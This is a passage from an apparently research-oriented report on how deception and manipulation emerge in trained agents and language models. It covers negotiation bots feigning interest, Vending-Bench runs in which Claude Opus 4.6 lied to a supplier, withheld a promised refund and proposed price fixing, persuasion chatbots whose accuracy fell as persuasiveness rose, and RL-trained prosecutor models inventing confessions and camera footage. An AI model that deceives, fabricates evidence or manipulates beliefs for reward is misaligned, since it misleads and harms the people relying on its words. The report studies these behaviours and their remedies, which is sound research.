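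The self-interested listener could learn during training that its partner's symbols were worthless. It could not punish individual lies, because the agents remembered nothing from earlier games. Cao and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why cheap talk failed. But memory can also help an agent exploit others. In a further experiment, a self-interested agent trained with a community of ten others, one of which was prosocial. Name tags on the others let it recognize the prosocial agent, which was the easiest to exploit. When proposals were visible, the tags raised its earnings against that agent from 81% to 96% of the maximum if it moved first, and from 76% to 95% if it moved second.

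### Adjusting the degree of conflict

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch et al., 2021) trained speaker and listener networks whose interests ranged from identical to directly opposed. The speaker sees its target, a point on a circle. The listener's target lies b degrees further around, but the listener sees only the speaker's message before it picks a point. Each agent's loss is the number of degrees between that point and its own target. At b = 0° the targets coincide, and at b = 180° any move toward one target is an equal move away from the other. If the messages carry no information, each agent's average loss is 90°.

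Communication weakened as the conflict grew, and signaling failed once the conflict reached about 120°. Partial conflict therefore doesn't rule out learning to communicate, although earlier negative results had suggested it did. Total conflict has received little study. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, found only one study in which agents compete for rewards without any common goal.

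Signaling lasted surprisingly far. By Crawford and Sobel's reasoning, no informative code should be stable on this circle unless b is zero. Their condition makes each range of numbers longer than its neighbor by a fixed amount. On a line this can continue until the line ends, but around a circle the first range would have to be longer than itself. The networks presumably communicated because they were still adjusting to each other. The speaker shifts its messages to pull the listener closer, the listener corrects for the shift, and the messages remain informative in the meantime.

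In that situation, the agent that learns faster has the advantage. If the speaker keeps using the same detailed code, the listener learns to decode it and goes to its own target, which leaves the speaker off by b degrees. If the listener instead keeps interpreting messages the same way, the speaker can choose whichever message leads the listener to the speaker's target, which leaves the listener off by b degrees. At b = 120°, the slower learner would do better with no messages at all, since its error would then be only 90°. Noukhovitch and colleagues observed listeners exploiting speakers in this way. A high score for one agent therefore doesn't show that communication benefits both.

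Noukhovitch and colleagues also tried and failed to reproduce the cheap-talk result from the bargaining game, so the gap between 95% and 99% is weak evidence. When they changed the game slightly, self-interested agents did communicate. They conclude that communication emerges only if both agents benefit from it, which is a weaker condition than sharing a reward.

### Measuring whether anyone is listening

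Researchers in all these studies need a way to tell whether a message means anything. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) showed how easily a common test misleads. Two agents saw a table of both players' payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. The researchers drew new payoffs at random each round, so the agents' interests only partly aligned. After training, one agent's messages clearly indicated what it was about to do, which looked like positive signaling.

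The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before the other agent received it. The messages agents sent could no longer inform the other agent, but they still predicted the sender's next action about as well as before. In the smallest games, the measured dependence between message and action was 0.198 with scrambled messages and 0.202 with real ones. A single network produced both the action and the message, so information about the action leaked into the message by accident. With separate networks, the dependence fell to 0.028.

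The listeners mostly ignored the real messages too. When Lowe and colleagues swapped one message for another and kept everything else the same, the listener's choice barely changed in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. The payoff table already gave the listener most of the information that a message could.

A message can also change what agents do without containing any information about them or their surroundings. Two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge, for example, could let a coin toss decide who goes first, and a random message that both agents can see could serve the same purpose. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether a message depends on what the speaker knows and whether it affects the listener. The robots that lit up far from the food would have passed both tests, since their lights depended on where they were and influenced where others went.

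### Rewarding a speaker for its influence

An agent can also be rewarded simply for influencing other agents. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, placed several agents in two games about gathering apples. In one, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, and in the other, the agents must avoid overharvesting. Each agent sees only the part of the map around it and sends a symbol to all the others at every step.

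The speaker's reward for a message m compares what a listener does after hearing it with what the listener would do on average across the messages the speaker might have sent:

influence = D_KL[ p(action | m) ‖ p(action) ]

Here D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure RLHF uses to keep a model near its base policy. If a listener would turn left 50% of the time without the message and 90% of the time with it, the speaker's reward is about 0.37. If the listener ignores the message, the reward is zero. The formula has no term for whether the message is true. As *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out, the reward for influence is the same whether or not the influence benefits the influencer or its targets.

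Even so, the messages were useful. Agents with the influence reward gathered more apples as a group than agents whose messages earned only the game's ordinary reward. In the river game, training the messages on influence alone gave the best results. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to the listeners' training, which rewarded their actions only for the apples they collected. A listener would learn to respond to a symbol only if doing so helped it collect apples, so the speaker could gain influence only by sending useful information.

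The results support this explanation. Speakers used their symbols more consistently to indicate their own actions, and influence was sparse, exceeding its average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Across 100 training configurations, the agents that others influenced most also earned higher individual rewards, with correlations of 0.67 in the river game and 0.34 in the other game. These results measure accuracy only indirectly, because the researchers never scored messages as true or false. The correlations could also arise partly because agents that learn well are better at both listening and finding apples.

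Jaques and colleagues caution that their agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that sent unreliable messages would have lost its influence over time. They expect no such guarantee when speaker and listener meet only once. They also distinguish influence through messages, which an agent can ignore, from influence through actions. Rewarding the second kind could encourage obstruction, because an agent can't ignore a rival standing in its way. If the listener had stopped learning, a speaker rewarded for influence could search for any symbol that triggered a large reaction, and the listener would keep reacting whether or not it lost apples as a result.

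### Success without shared meaning

Even when the reward depends on helping the listener, speaker and listener may understand a message differently. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a version of the Lewis game in which they take turns as speaker and listener. The state is either red or green. The speaker learns only whether the round succeeded, not which action the listener took.

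Pairs of agents ended up earning the maximum reward, but the listener took the action that the speaker would have taken on hearing the same signal in only 49% of rounds. In about 40% of the 1,000 runs, the two actions always matched, and in another 40% they never did. Suppose Ann says "x" for red, and Ben reads "x" as red. Ben says "y" for red, and Ann reads "y" as red. Both conversations succeed every time, although Ann and Ben use "x" and "y" in opposite ways when they speak.

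The problem appears when a third agent joins, hears "x" for red from Ann and "x" for green from Ben, and keeps no separate record for each speaker. After 10,000 more rounds, the average reward was 0.80 out of 1. Three agents that all talked to one another from the start almost always developed a common code, and a fourth could join later without lasting trouble. When two of the three could not talk to each other, misunderstandings persisted. Listener success can therefore show that two agents communicate well with each other without showing that anyone else could rely on their words.

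### Negotiating in English

Agents that invent their own symbols have no established meanings to violate. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Mike Lewis, Denis Yarats and colleagues (2017) instead trained bots to negotiate in English. They collected 5,808 negotiations between people over books, hats and balls. Both sides could see the items, but each knew only its own values for them, which totaled 10 points for the whole pool. The researchers first trained a bot to imitate these conversations, then improved it with RL, rewarding it for the points it got from the deal. If the two sides failed to agree, both got zero points.

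Lewis and colleagues read the transcripts and found numerous cases of bots showing interest in an item that was worth nothing to them so they could later give it up as a "compromise". This is deception in the sense used here, since the other side forms a false belief and the bot gains from it. Nobody had programmed the tactic. However, the researchers did not measure how often bots misstated their values before and after RL, and the bots could have learned some of this from the human conversations, since people also bluff in negotiations.

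During RL, the bot practiced against a fixed copy of the imitation bot. Lewis and colleagues had tried training both sides together, but the bots drifted away from human language. Points depended only on the final division, so a garbled phrase that led to a good deal earned as much as a grammatical sentence. If both sides were learning, each could adapt to the other's garbling. Freezing one bot kept the conversation in English, because the learning bot had to use phrases its partner already understood.

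The freezing also removed the listener's defense. The partner could not learn that a sudden enthusiasm for hats might be a bluff. The scores against it and against people, who could respond as they liked, differ accordingly:

| Bot | Average points against the fixed bot (bot vs. partner) | Deals reached | Average points against people (bot vs. person) | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 vs. 5.5 | 88% | 4.7 vs. 5.8 | 77% |
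| With RL | 7.1 vs. 4.2 | 90% | 4.3 vs. 5.0 | 67% |
| With RL and planning ahead | 8.3 vs. 4.2 | 94% | 4.6 vs. 4.2 | 57% |

The bots in the last row also simulated how the conversation might continue before choosing each reply. RL raised the bot's score from 5.4 to 7.1 against the fixed partner but lowered it from 4.7 to 4.3 against people, because more negotiations ended without a deal. When the RL bot did reach a deal with a person, it earned slightly more than the imitation bot (6.4 points versus 6.2). The bots had learned to hold out against a partner that gave in, and people were more willing to walk away. These figures cover the whole negotiating style, and feigned interest was only part of it, but they show that success against a fixed listener can be a poor predictor of success against one that is free to react.

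Current language models speak fluent English without any such training, and some of them bluff when bluffing serves their goal. Andon Labs, which tests how well AI models run businesses, has a test called Vending-Bench in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The model has to find suppliers and haggle with them by email, and its score is its final bank balance. In February 2026 the company published results for Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, which had instructions to do whatever it took to maximize the balance. It finished with about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. It told a supplier that it bought exclusively from them while also ordering elsewhere, and it promised a customer a refund that it never sent. When it competed with other models' machines, it proposed that they fix prices.

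The lie about exclusivity resembles the 2017 bots' feigned interest in worthless hats, since both misrepresent the speaker's preferences or alternatives to get a better deal. But the bots learned this behavior from a reward for points, whereas Vending-Bench tests models without training them. Its results show what a model will do when given such a goal, but not which part of its earlier training made it willing. The suppliers are also simulated, so a lie in one run cannot make them more suspicious in the next.

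Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, tested language models in a setting where they could keep track of one another's lies. The models managed industry, armies and a shared natural resource, and could announce whom they would attack next. Some acted against their announcements even without permission to lie. Explicit permission made deception more frequent, mostly through bluffs and diversions and less often through attacks on players they had promised to spare. In some runs, each model also learned how well its neighbors' past announcements had matched their actions. When the models had this record, they used up less of the shared resource. Telling them how much of the resource was left reduced both its depletion and the rate of lying.

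## Chatbots trained to change people's political opinions

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used real people's reactions to make chatbots more persuasive, then tested the chatbots on real people. The negotiating bots of 2017, by contrast, practiced on a program that could not become suspicious. The 2025 study is the largest of its kind. Across three experiments, 76,977 participants talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The persuasion training used a reward on belief, because it rewarded a predicted change in the listener's opinion.

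### Measuring opinions and accuracy

The participants were UK adults who take paid surveys online, and many took part more than once. Each received a policy statement, for example that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated how much they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. They then explained their view in writing, talked with a chatbot for an average of nine minutes, and answered the same questions again. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them to agree with the statement without revealing this goal.

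People may change their answers just because they thought about the question. A control group therefore went through the same steps but chatted about something non-political, such as dogs or printed books. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions at the end, adjusted for where each participant started. If the persuaded group ends at 64 and the control group at 55, the effect is 9 percentage points.

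The researchers told the chatbot which side to argue and, in about half of the conversations, what the participant thought beforehand and why, but gave it no facts to support its arguments. The participants knew from the consent form that they might be talking with an AI. Afterward they learned that it had been trying to persuade them, but not which of its claims were false, so they had little chance to learn to distrust it.

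To measure accuracy, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o extract every claim that a fact-checker could look up. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and claims above 50 counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers repeated the work on 198 messages, and their averaged results correlated with the model's at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. These messages all came from GPT-4o, so the scoring's reliability for other models is less certain.

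The accuracy scores for the messages don't penalize omission. A chatbot that presented only the true facts favorable to its side could score 100, although selective omission counts as manipulation in the sense used here. The researchers also didn't test what participants knew about the issue afterward, so it's unclear whether the messages made their beliefs more or less accurate.

### Imitation and selection

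In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared two kinds of persuasion training on two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion. They had already trained both versions for ordinary conversation, and they instructed every chatbot to persuade, including those that received no further training.

The first method trained Llama to imitate the replies in persuasive conversations. The researchers took conversations from the first experiment and discarded those with the least persuasive models. For the rest, they predicted each participant's final opinion from the initial opinion, the issue and personal details such as age and party. They kept the quarter of conversations in which participants had moved furthest beyond the prediction, and trained Llama on about 9,300 of these.

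The second method used a reward model. The researchers cut 56,283 earlier conversations off after each turn and trained GPT-4o to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the full one would be. When a new participant wrote a message, the chatbot drafted 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. The reward model stayed fixed, so it could not learn to discount the chatbot's replies either.

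This kind of selection is milder than the RL described earlier because it doesn't change the chatbot itself. Choosing the best of 12 drafts makes any particular reply at most 12 times as likely.

Some chatbots received neither method and some received both, which allowed the researchers to estimate each method's separate effect:

| Method | Opinion change (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) | Claims per conversation |
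|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 | +0.42 |
| Reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 | +1.15 |

The reward model helped the small Llama most. It raised that chatbot's effect from 5.9 to 9.0 points, a gain of 51%, and made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

Imitation probably made Llama more accurate because most of the conversations available to imitate came from GPT-4o. About 85% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate in the first experiment, compared with 71% and 77% for the two Llama models without persuasion training in the second. Imitation may have failed to increase persuasion because people also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The conversations with the largest shifts would then include many in which the chatbot was not especially persuasive.

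The two methods' effects on persuasion were roughly additive. If their effects on accuracy were too, a chatbot with both would be about 2.6 points more persuasive and 2.7 points more accurate than one with neither. The reward model reduced accuracy, but the loss was small enough for better training data to outweigh.

The reward model also had a smaller effect on commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, raising their persuasiveness by 0.63 points on average with no clear effect on accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models' drafts were too similar to offer much choice. The evidence that training on opinion change reduces accuracy therefore comes from two models in one family.

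### Where accuracy fell further

The chatbots' claims had an average accuracy score of 77 out of 100, and 81% of them counted as accurate. Changes in the instructions reduced accuracy more than the reward model did.

Each chatbot received one of eight instructions. Chatbots given the basic instruction, to be as persuasive as possible, had an average effect of 8.3 points. Those told to present facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, which is 27% larger. But under this instruction only 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the others. For GPT-4.5, the share of accurate claims fell from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third.

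OpenAI's own training also made a difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, but 76% of the newer version's claims were accurate, compared with 89% of the older version's. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a reward for persuasion was responsible.

Greater persuasiveness and lower accuracy did not always go together. Among models the researchers trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training was associated with about 1.8 more points of opinion change and 5 more points of accuracy. Grok-3, from the company xAI, was about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, although only 69% of its claims were accurate.

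Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training, to estimate what somebody could achieve by combining every advantage. These conversations shifted opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% overall. Multiplying these averages suggests that listeners heard more than three times as many true claims as usual, and about seven times as many false ones.

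### The role of information density

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the persuasion to information density, defined as the number of checkable claims per conversation. When they compared the eight instructions across all the experiments, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more opinion change. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across their experimental conditions, and for 75% among the commercial models.

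The pattern in the third experiment is less tidy:

| Instruction | Claims per conversation | Opinion change compared with the basic instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Present facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Mix any of the strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Basic: be as persuasive as possible | 4.3 | 0 |
| Tell stories | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Show that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.9 |
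| Appeal to the listener's moral values | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Listen first, then argue | 2.4 | −3.5 |

Chatbots that stressed how many other people agreed made almost three times as many claims as those given the basic instruction, but were slightly less persuasive. Persuasiveness evidently depends on what the claims are about as well as how many there are.

Information density also explains only part of the reward model's effect. At 0.30 points per claim, its 1.15 extra claims would add about 0.35 points, roughly a seventh of its 2.32-point gain. The reward model must have selected for something else too, perhaps better-chosen facts or replies that responded more directly to what the listener had said.

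A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), provides stronger evidence that volume matters. It compared newer models, instructed to persuade through information, with people, including 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters based on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap to 4.1 points, measured against the AI in a second study.

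The AI normally answered almost at once with 294 words. The researchers then made it wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words, as the debaters did. Its claims dropped from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them.

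The test doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, because the AI's messages became shorter and slower as well as less dense. But when the researchers analyzed claims and words together, the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words.

### Do false claims persuade better?

None of this shows that false claims make chatbots more persuasive. The inaccuracy may be a byproduct of making more claims, since a model pushed to supply more facts could run out of true ones and add false ones.

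Selection can spread false claims even if the reward model does not score claims higher for being false. Suppose each claim has a 20% chance of being false. A reply with one claim then contains a falsehood 20% of the time, and a reply with three claims 49% of the time. If the reward model scores replies with three claims higher, the covariance in the formula for RL is positive, and listeners hear more false claims. But in this example 80% of claims would still be true, whereas the real reward model lowered the share of true claims. Either the additional claims were less reliable, or the reward model gave higher scores to a type of claim that is often wrong, such as precise figures, or false claims persuaded better.

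Hackenburg and colleagues tested the last possibility by telling the large Llama model to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary instruction to present facts, this reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.5 points, and persuasion fell by 0.7 points, which could be chance. They take this as some evidence that the inaccuracy is a byproduct. The evidence is weak because the instruction hardly changed what the chatbot did. Fact-based persuasion in that experiment averaged about nine claims per conversation, so 2.5 points amounts to one additional false claim in every four or five conversations. Even if a false claim persuaded twice as well as a true one, the effect would be too small to detect.

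They also compared all their experimental conditions to see whether those with more false claims were more persuasive, controlling for the total number of claims. False claims had no clear advantage in any of the experiments. In the third, each true claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each false claim with 0.30 points less than that, or practically nothing. The penalty for false claims was more than ten times as large in the first set of conversations, probably because the weakest models there both made more mistakes and argued badly. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because false claims may be a sign of a poor persuader without themselves making it less persuasive.

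The 2026 data point to a different conclusion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 human and AI conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants had great difficulty telling them apart. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had "lied or made things up".

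The byproduct explanation offers little reassurance if true and false claims persuade equally well, because a chatbot that has run out of true claims can still gain by making up false ones.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to vary the truth of the claims while keeping their number fixed. They could take a set of persuasive replies, replace some of the true claims in half of them with false ones of similar length and precision, and compare how much the two halves change people's opinions. They could also give the chatbot a large file of verified facts. If it had been making false claims because it ran out of true ones, its accuracy should recover with no loss of persuasion. If false claims persuade better, the reward model would keep selecting them, and removing them would make the chatbot less persuasive.

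It would also help to fact-check the drafts that the reward model rejected along with the ones it chose. This would show whether the model gave higher scores to replies with false claims than to accurate replies with the same number of claims. It wouldn't require new participants, but it would measure the reward model's predictions about people, not how people actually respond.

### How long the changes last and how many people they reach

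The opinion changes faded but did not disappear quickly. In the 2025 study, conversations with GPT-4o shifted opinions by about 9 points immediately, and 36% to 42% of that effect remained a month later. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers argue that participants who had only been saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear would not have kept this up for months.

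Rewarding a chatbot for getting people to act, rather than for changing their opinions, might encourage different messages. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people signing a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. Instructions to provide information about the issue had relatively larger effects on attitudes but not on behavior, and people who felt they had learned more changed their attitudes more but were no more likely to act. If providing dense information makes a chatbot less accurate, rewarding it for signatures could reduce accuracy less than rewarding it for changed opinions. It could also favor pressuring people, which accuracy scores don't measure.

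In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade. They built a general-purpose assistant and had 3,160 Americans use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's assistant had instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about it.

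The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The covert persuasion shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation shifted it by about 21 points.

The main obstacle was that, after five weeks, only a third of the users in the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the assistant's home page, but 40% of users still never encountered the subject. When the researchers instead paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that covertly favored it, opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and part of the change remained three weeks later.

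Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. But their assistant followed written instructions and was not trained on whether it persuaded people. If a company rewarded an assistant based on its users' opinions over several weeks, the assistant could get more reward by steering ordinary conversations toward the political issue, as well as by arguing better.

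## Models trained to persuade simulated jurors, buyers and voters

Paying people to listen is expensive, so many researchers who train persuasive models use a second language model as the listener. They can then run thousands of conversations and decide in advance what is true, which makes invented claims easier to count. Several of these experiments build on *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), in which the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow work out how much a speaker can influence a listener without lying.

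### A prosecutor who never lies

In their best-known example, a prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. Before seeing any evidence, the judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty. This belief is the judge's prior. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which tests to order, and must report the result truthfully, whatever it is. The judge knows what the prosecutor chose.

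Suppose there are 100 defendants, 30 of whom are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits them all. If a thorough investigation identifies the guilty ones, the judge convicts 30. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a less precise investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all.

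No investigation can lead the judge to convict more than 60% of the defendants. The judge interprets every result correctly, so the probabilities of guilt the judge assigns must average 30%, the prior, over all the defendants. If the judge assigns a probability of at least 50% to a share q of them, the average is at least 0.5 × q, so q can be at most 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. With a prior of 10%, the limit would be 20%.

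The prosecutor has told no lies, so a fact-checker looking for false statements would find nothing wrong. The judge's beliefs have even become more accurate, with the average squared error falling from 0.21 to 0.15. But the judge decides only 70 of the 100 cases correctly, as many as the judge would get right by acquitting everyone without a hearing. A thorough investigation would have made all 100 verdicts correct.

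The prosecutor has this power because the reports must be honest. If the prosecutor could misreport results, a judge who knew it would ignore the reports, as in Crawford and Sobel's babbling equilibrium, and acquit everyone. A judge who wrongly trusted the reports would convict all 100.

The averaging argument also applies to rewards based on the listener's belief. If the listener's prior is right and the listener understands how the speaker chooses its messages, the listener's average belief stays at the prior. A speaker rewarded for the average change in belief would then earn nothing, whatever it said. It can earn that reward only if the listener misunderstands how it chooses messages or starts with the wrong prior.

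### Training small models in persuasion games

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) turned this theory into a training environment. They took claims from four collections of debates and arguments. One model argued for a claim, either in a single message or over three rounds, and a listener model chose one of seven positions from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The speaker was rewarded for how far the listener's position moved toward "strongly support". Cheng and You treat the position as an action, but in this report's terms it is a belief, so the speaker was rewarded for changing what the listener believed.

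The trained speaker was a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. Its listener, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, stayed fixed. Training raised the average shift over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38 points on the seven-point scale. With a single message, the shift was close to zero before and after training. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, produced a shift of 1.27 points over three rounds without this training.

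The trained speaker also did better against listeners it had not trained with. The shift it produced over three rounds rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 points against a Mistral model and from 0.80 to 0.87 against a Qwen model. Cheng and You take this as a sign that the speaker had learned more than the quirks of one listener. In their example transcripts, the trained speaker includes more information and expresses claims with more calibrated confidence. The most common strategies they found across small and large models were citing evidence, establishing credibility and stressing the impact of an issue.

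These habits look respectable, but the model was trained without a constraint in Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, where the prosecutor must report whatever the investigation finds. The model could write anything, and its listener never learned how it chose its words. Many of the claims were also matters of opinion, so the arguments for them couldn't be checked against a fixed set of facts.

### Prosecutors that invent evidence

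In October 2026, Wei, Desai and colleagues trained models to argue cases heard between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court (*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*). Each of the 1,221 cases comes with a numbered list of evidence. The researchers used 1,121 cases for training and held out 100 for testing.

The speaker plays the prosecutor and sees the whole list. The juror sees only a description of the case and whatever the prosecutor presents over three rounds, and it reports a probability of guilt after each round. The prosecutor's instructions include "Be honest about what you present". The juror is warned that the prosecutor wants a conviction and may leave things out, but is also told that "the evidence they do reveal is always true".

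The prosecutors were two Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A larger Qwen model played the juror and was not trained. The reward was the juror's final probability of guilt minus its initial one, plus a small bonus for using the right format. In each of 100 training steps, the researchers had the prosecutor make several attempts at each case and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. A neutral juror started at a 50% probability of guilt. A stubborn one started at 10% and was told to demand overwhelming, corroborated proof.

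To measure accuracy, Wei and colleagues had a model compare the prosecutor's arguments with the evidence list. A claim counted as fabricated if it introduced a specific, checkable fact that was not on the list, such as a named witness, an object or a date. The same model checked for ten other "misaligned" strategies. Some distort the facts, such as misrepresenting real evidence. Others are coercive, such as telling the juror what probability to believe or misstating the burden of proof. People who reviewed the model's judgments on 30 transcripts agreed with 95% of those judgments.

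Against the stubborn juror, training raised the average belief shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model, out of a possible 0.9. Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. The number of different misaligned strategies per game grew by more than 25%, a much smaller increase, so the models mostly used their existing strategies more often. Nearly every test game contained a fabrication after training against the stubborn juror, compared with 73% after training against the neutral one.

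In one case, two men stood accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first round, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45%, citing the lack of an eyewitness or a confession. The 4B model's written reasoning identified this gap, and in the second round the model invented a handwritten confession and surveillance camera footage from a pub. The trial took place no later than 1913, so such footage could not have existed. By explaining its doubts, the juror had described the evidence that would convince it. A demanding listener may therefore get more fabrications, since the real evidence often can't satisfy it.

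The juror's average belief after training was 0.96. The 10% prior was an instruction, not an estimate of how many defendants were guilty, so real evidence could have justified some of the increase. But the untrained 4B model had the same evidence and raised the juror's belief to only 0.59 on average.

The juror could probably have caught many of the fabrications if it had seen the evidence list. The same model played the juror and later identified the fabrications for the researchers, and the main difference was that it had the list for the second task. Letting the juror check the list in some games would make fabrication riskier for the speaker.

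Wei and colleagues also tested the models on tasks outside their training, as a seller inviting a buyer to view a house and as a nutritionist advising a patient. Both models fabricated substantially more than before training, and the 8B model's number of fabrications more than doubled.

### Which strategies moved the juror

To find out what the reward favored, Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 transcripts from the two models. Some prompts gave no advice on strategy, some told the model to use one of 42 strategies, and some described all 42, of which 31 are legitimate. Because some cases have stronger evidence and some prompts produce better arguments, the researchers subtracted the average effect of each case and of each combination of prompt and model from the juror's final belief. If the juror was expected to end at 0.7 but ended at 0.8, the transcript counted as 0.1 above expectation.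 They made the same adjustment to the record of which strategies appeared, then correlated the adjusted strategy use with the adjusted beliefs.

Misrepresentation, false information and dictating the juror's belief were among the strategies most strongly associated with a higher final belief. Training had also amplified these strategies the most, as the covariance formula would predict. But some legitimate strategies ranked high too, including logical appeal and anchoring (setting an early reference point for the listener's judgment).

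Logical appeals may have had less room to increase during training because the prosecutor already used them in almost every game. Fabrications could still become more frequent and more dramatic.

The correlations don't prove that the false claims caused the shifts, because an argument with an invented witness may also be more specific and more confident than one without. Still, the result is less reassuring than Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study of chatbots and political opinions, in which false claims had no clear advantage. The juror had good reason to believe an invented confession, and a confession matters more in a trial than one extra statistic does in a political argument.

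### Lying or failing to notice

A model might fabricate a claim that it can recognize as unsupported, which Wei and colleagues call deception, or one that it fails to recognize as unsupported, which they call hallucination. This report's broader definition counts both as deception if the resulting false belief raises the reward, but they might need different remedies.

The researchers collected fabricated claims from each model before training, after 50 steps and after 100 steps. They then asked all three versions of the model whether each claim about the case was true. In one form of the test, the model saw only the case, the evidence and the claim. In the other, the researchers returned the model to its role as prosecutor and replayed the conversation until just before the fabrication, when the judge interrupted and required a truthful answer.

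The prosecutors' claims became easier to recognize as false as training went on, which fits the surveillance footage. But models with more training also accepted more fabrications as true. Models accepted more of them when playing the prosecutor than when asked directly.

Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrications are not deliberate. The evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because the test contained only false claims. A model that had become more inclined to answer "true" would have shown the same decline. Including real evidence in the test would show whether the models had lost the ability to tell it from fabrications or had only become less inclined to reject claims.

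### Remedies

Before RL, the researchers tried to teach the models to avoid misaligned strategies. They added definitions of all the permitted and forbidden strategies to the prompt. For some models, they also collected 614 arguments that used no misaligned strategy, written either by the model itself or by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and trained the model to imitate them. They then trained every model with RL for 100 steps, using the juror's belief as the only reward.

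These measures helped at first, but the effect faded as the models returned to the forbidden strategies during RL. Only the models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini kept some of their advantage. In some transcripts, the model listed the forbidden strategies in its reasoning and then used them in its argument.

The formula for the RL optimum suggests why a better start doesn't last. Wei and colleagues gave the penalty for moving away from the base policy a weight of 0.01, which roughly corresponds to β = 100. At the exact optimum, if one argument raised the juror's belief by 0.05 more than another, its odds relative to the other would be e⁵, or almost 150, times what they were under the base policy. A hundred steps of training move the policy toward that optimum but don't reach it.

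Changing the reward worked better. The researchers kept the guidance in the prompt and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of misaligned strategy that appeared in a game.

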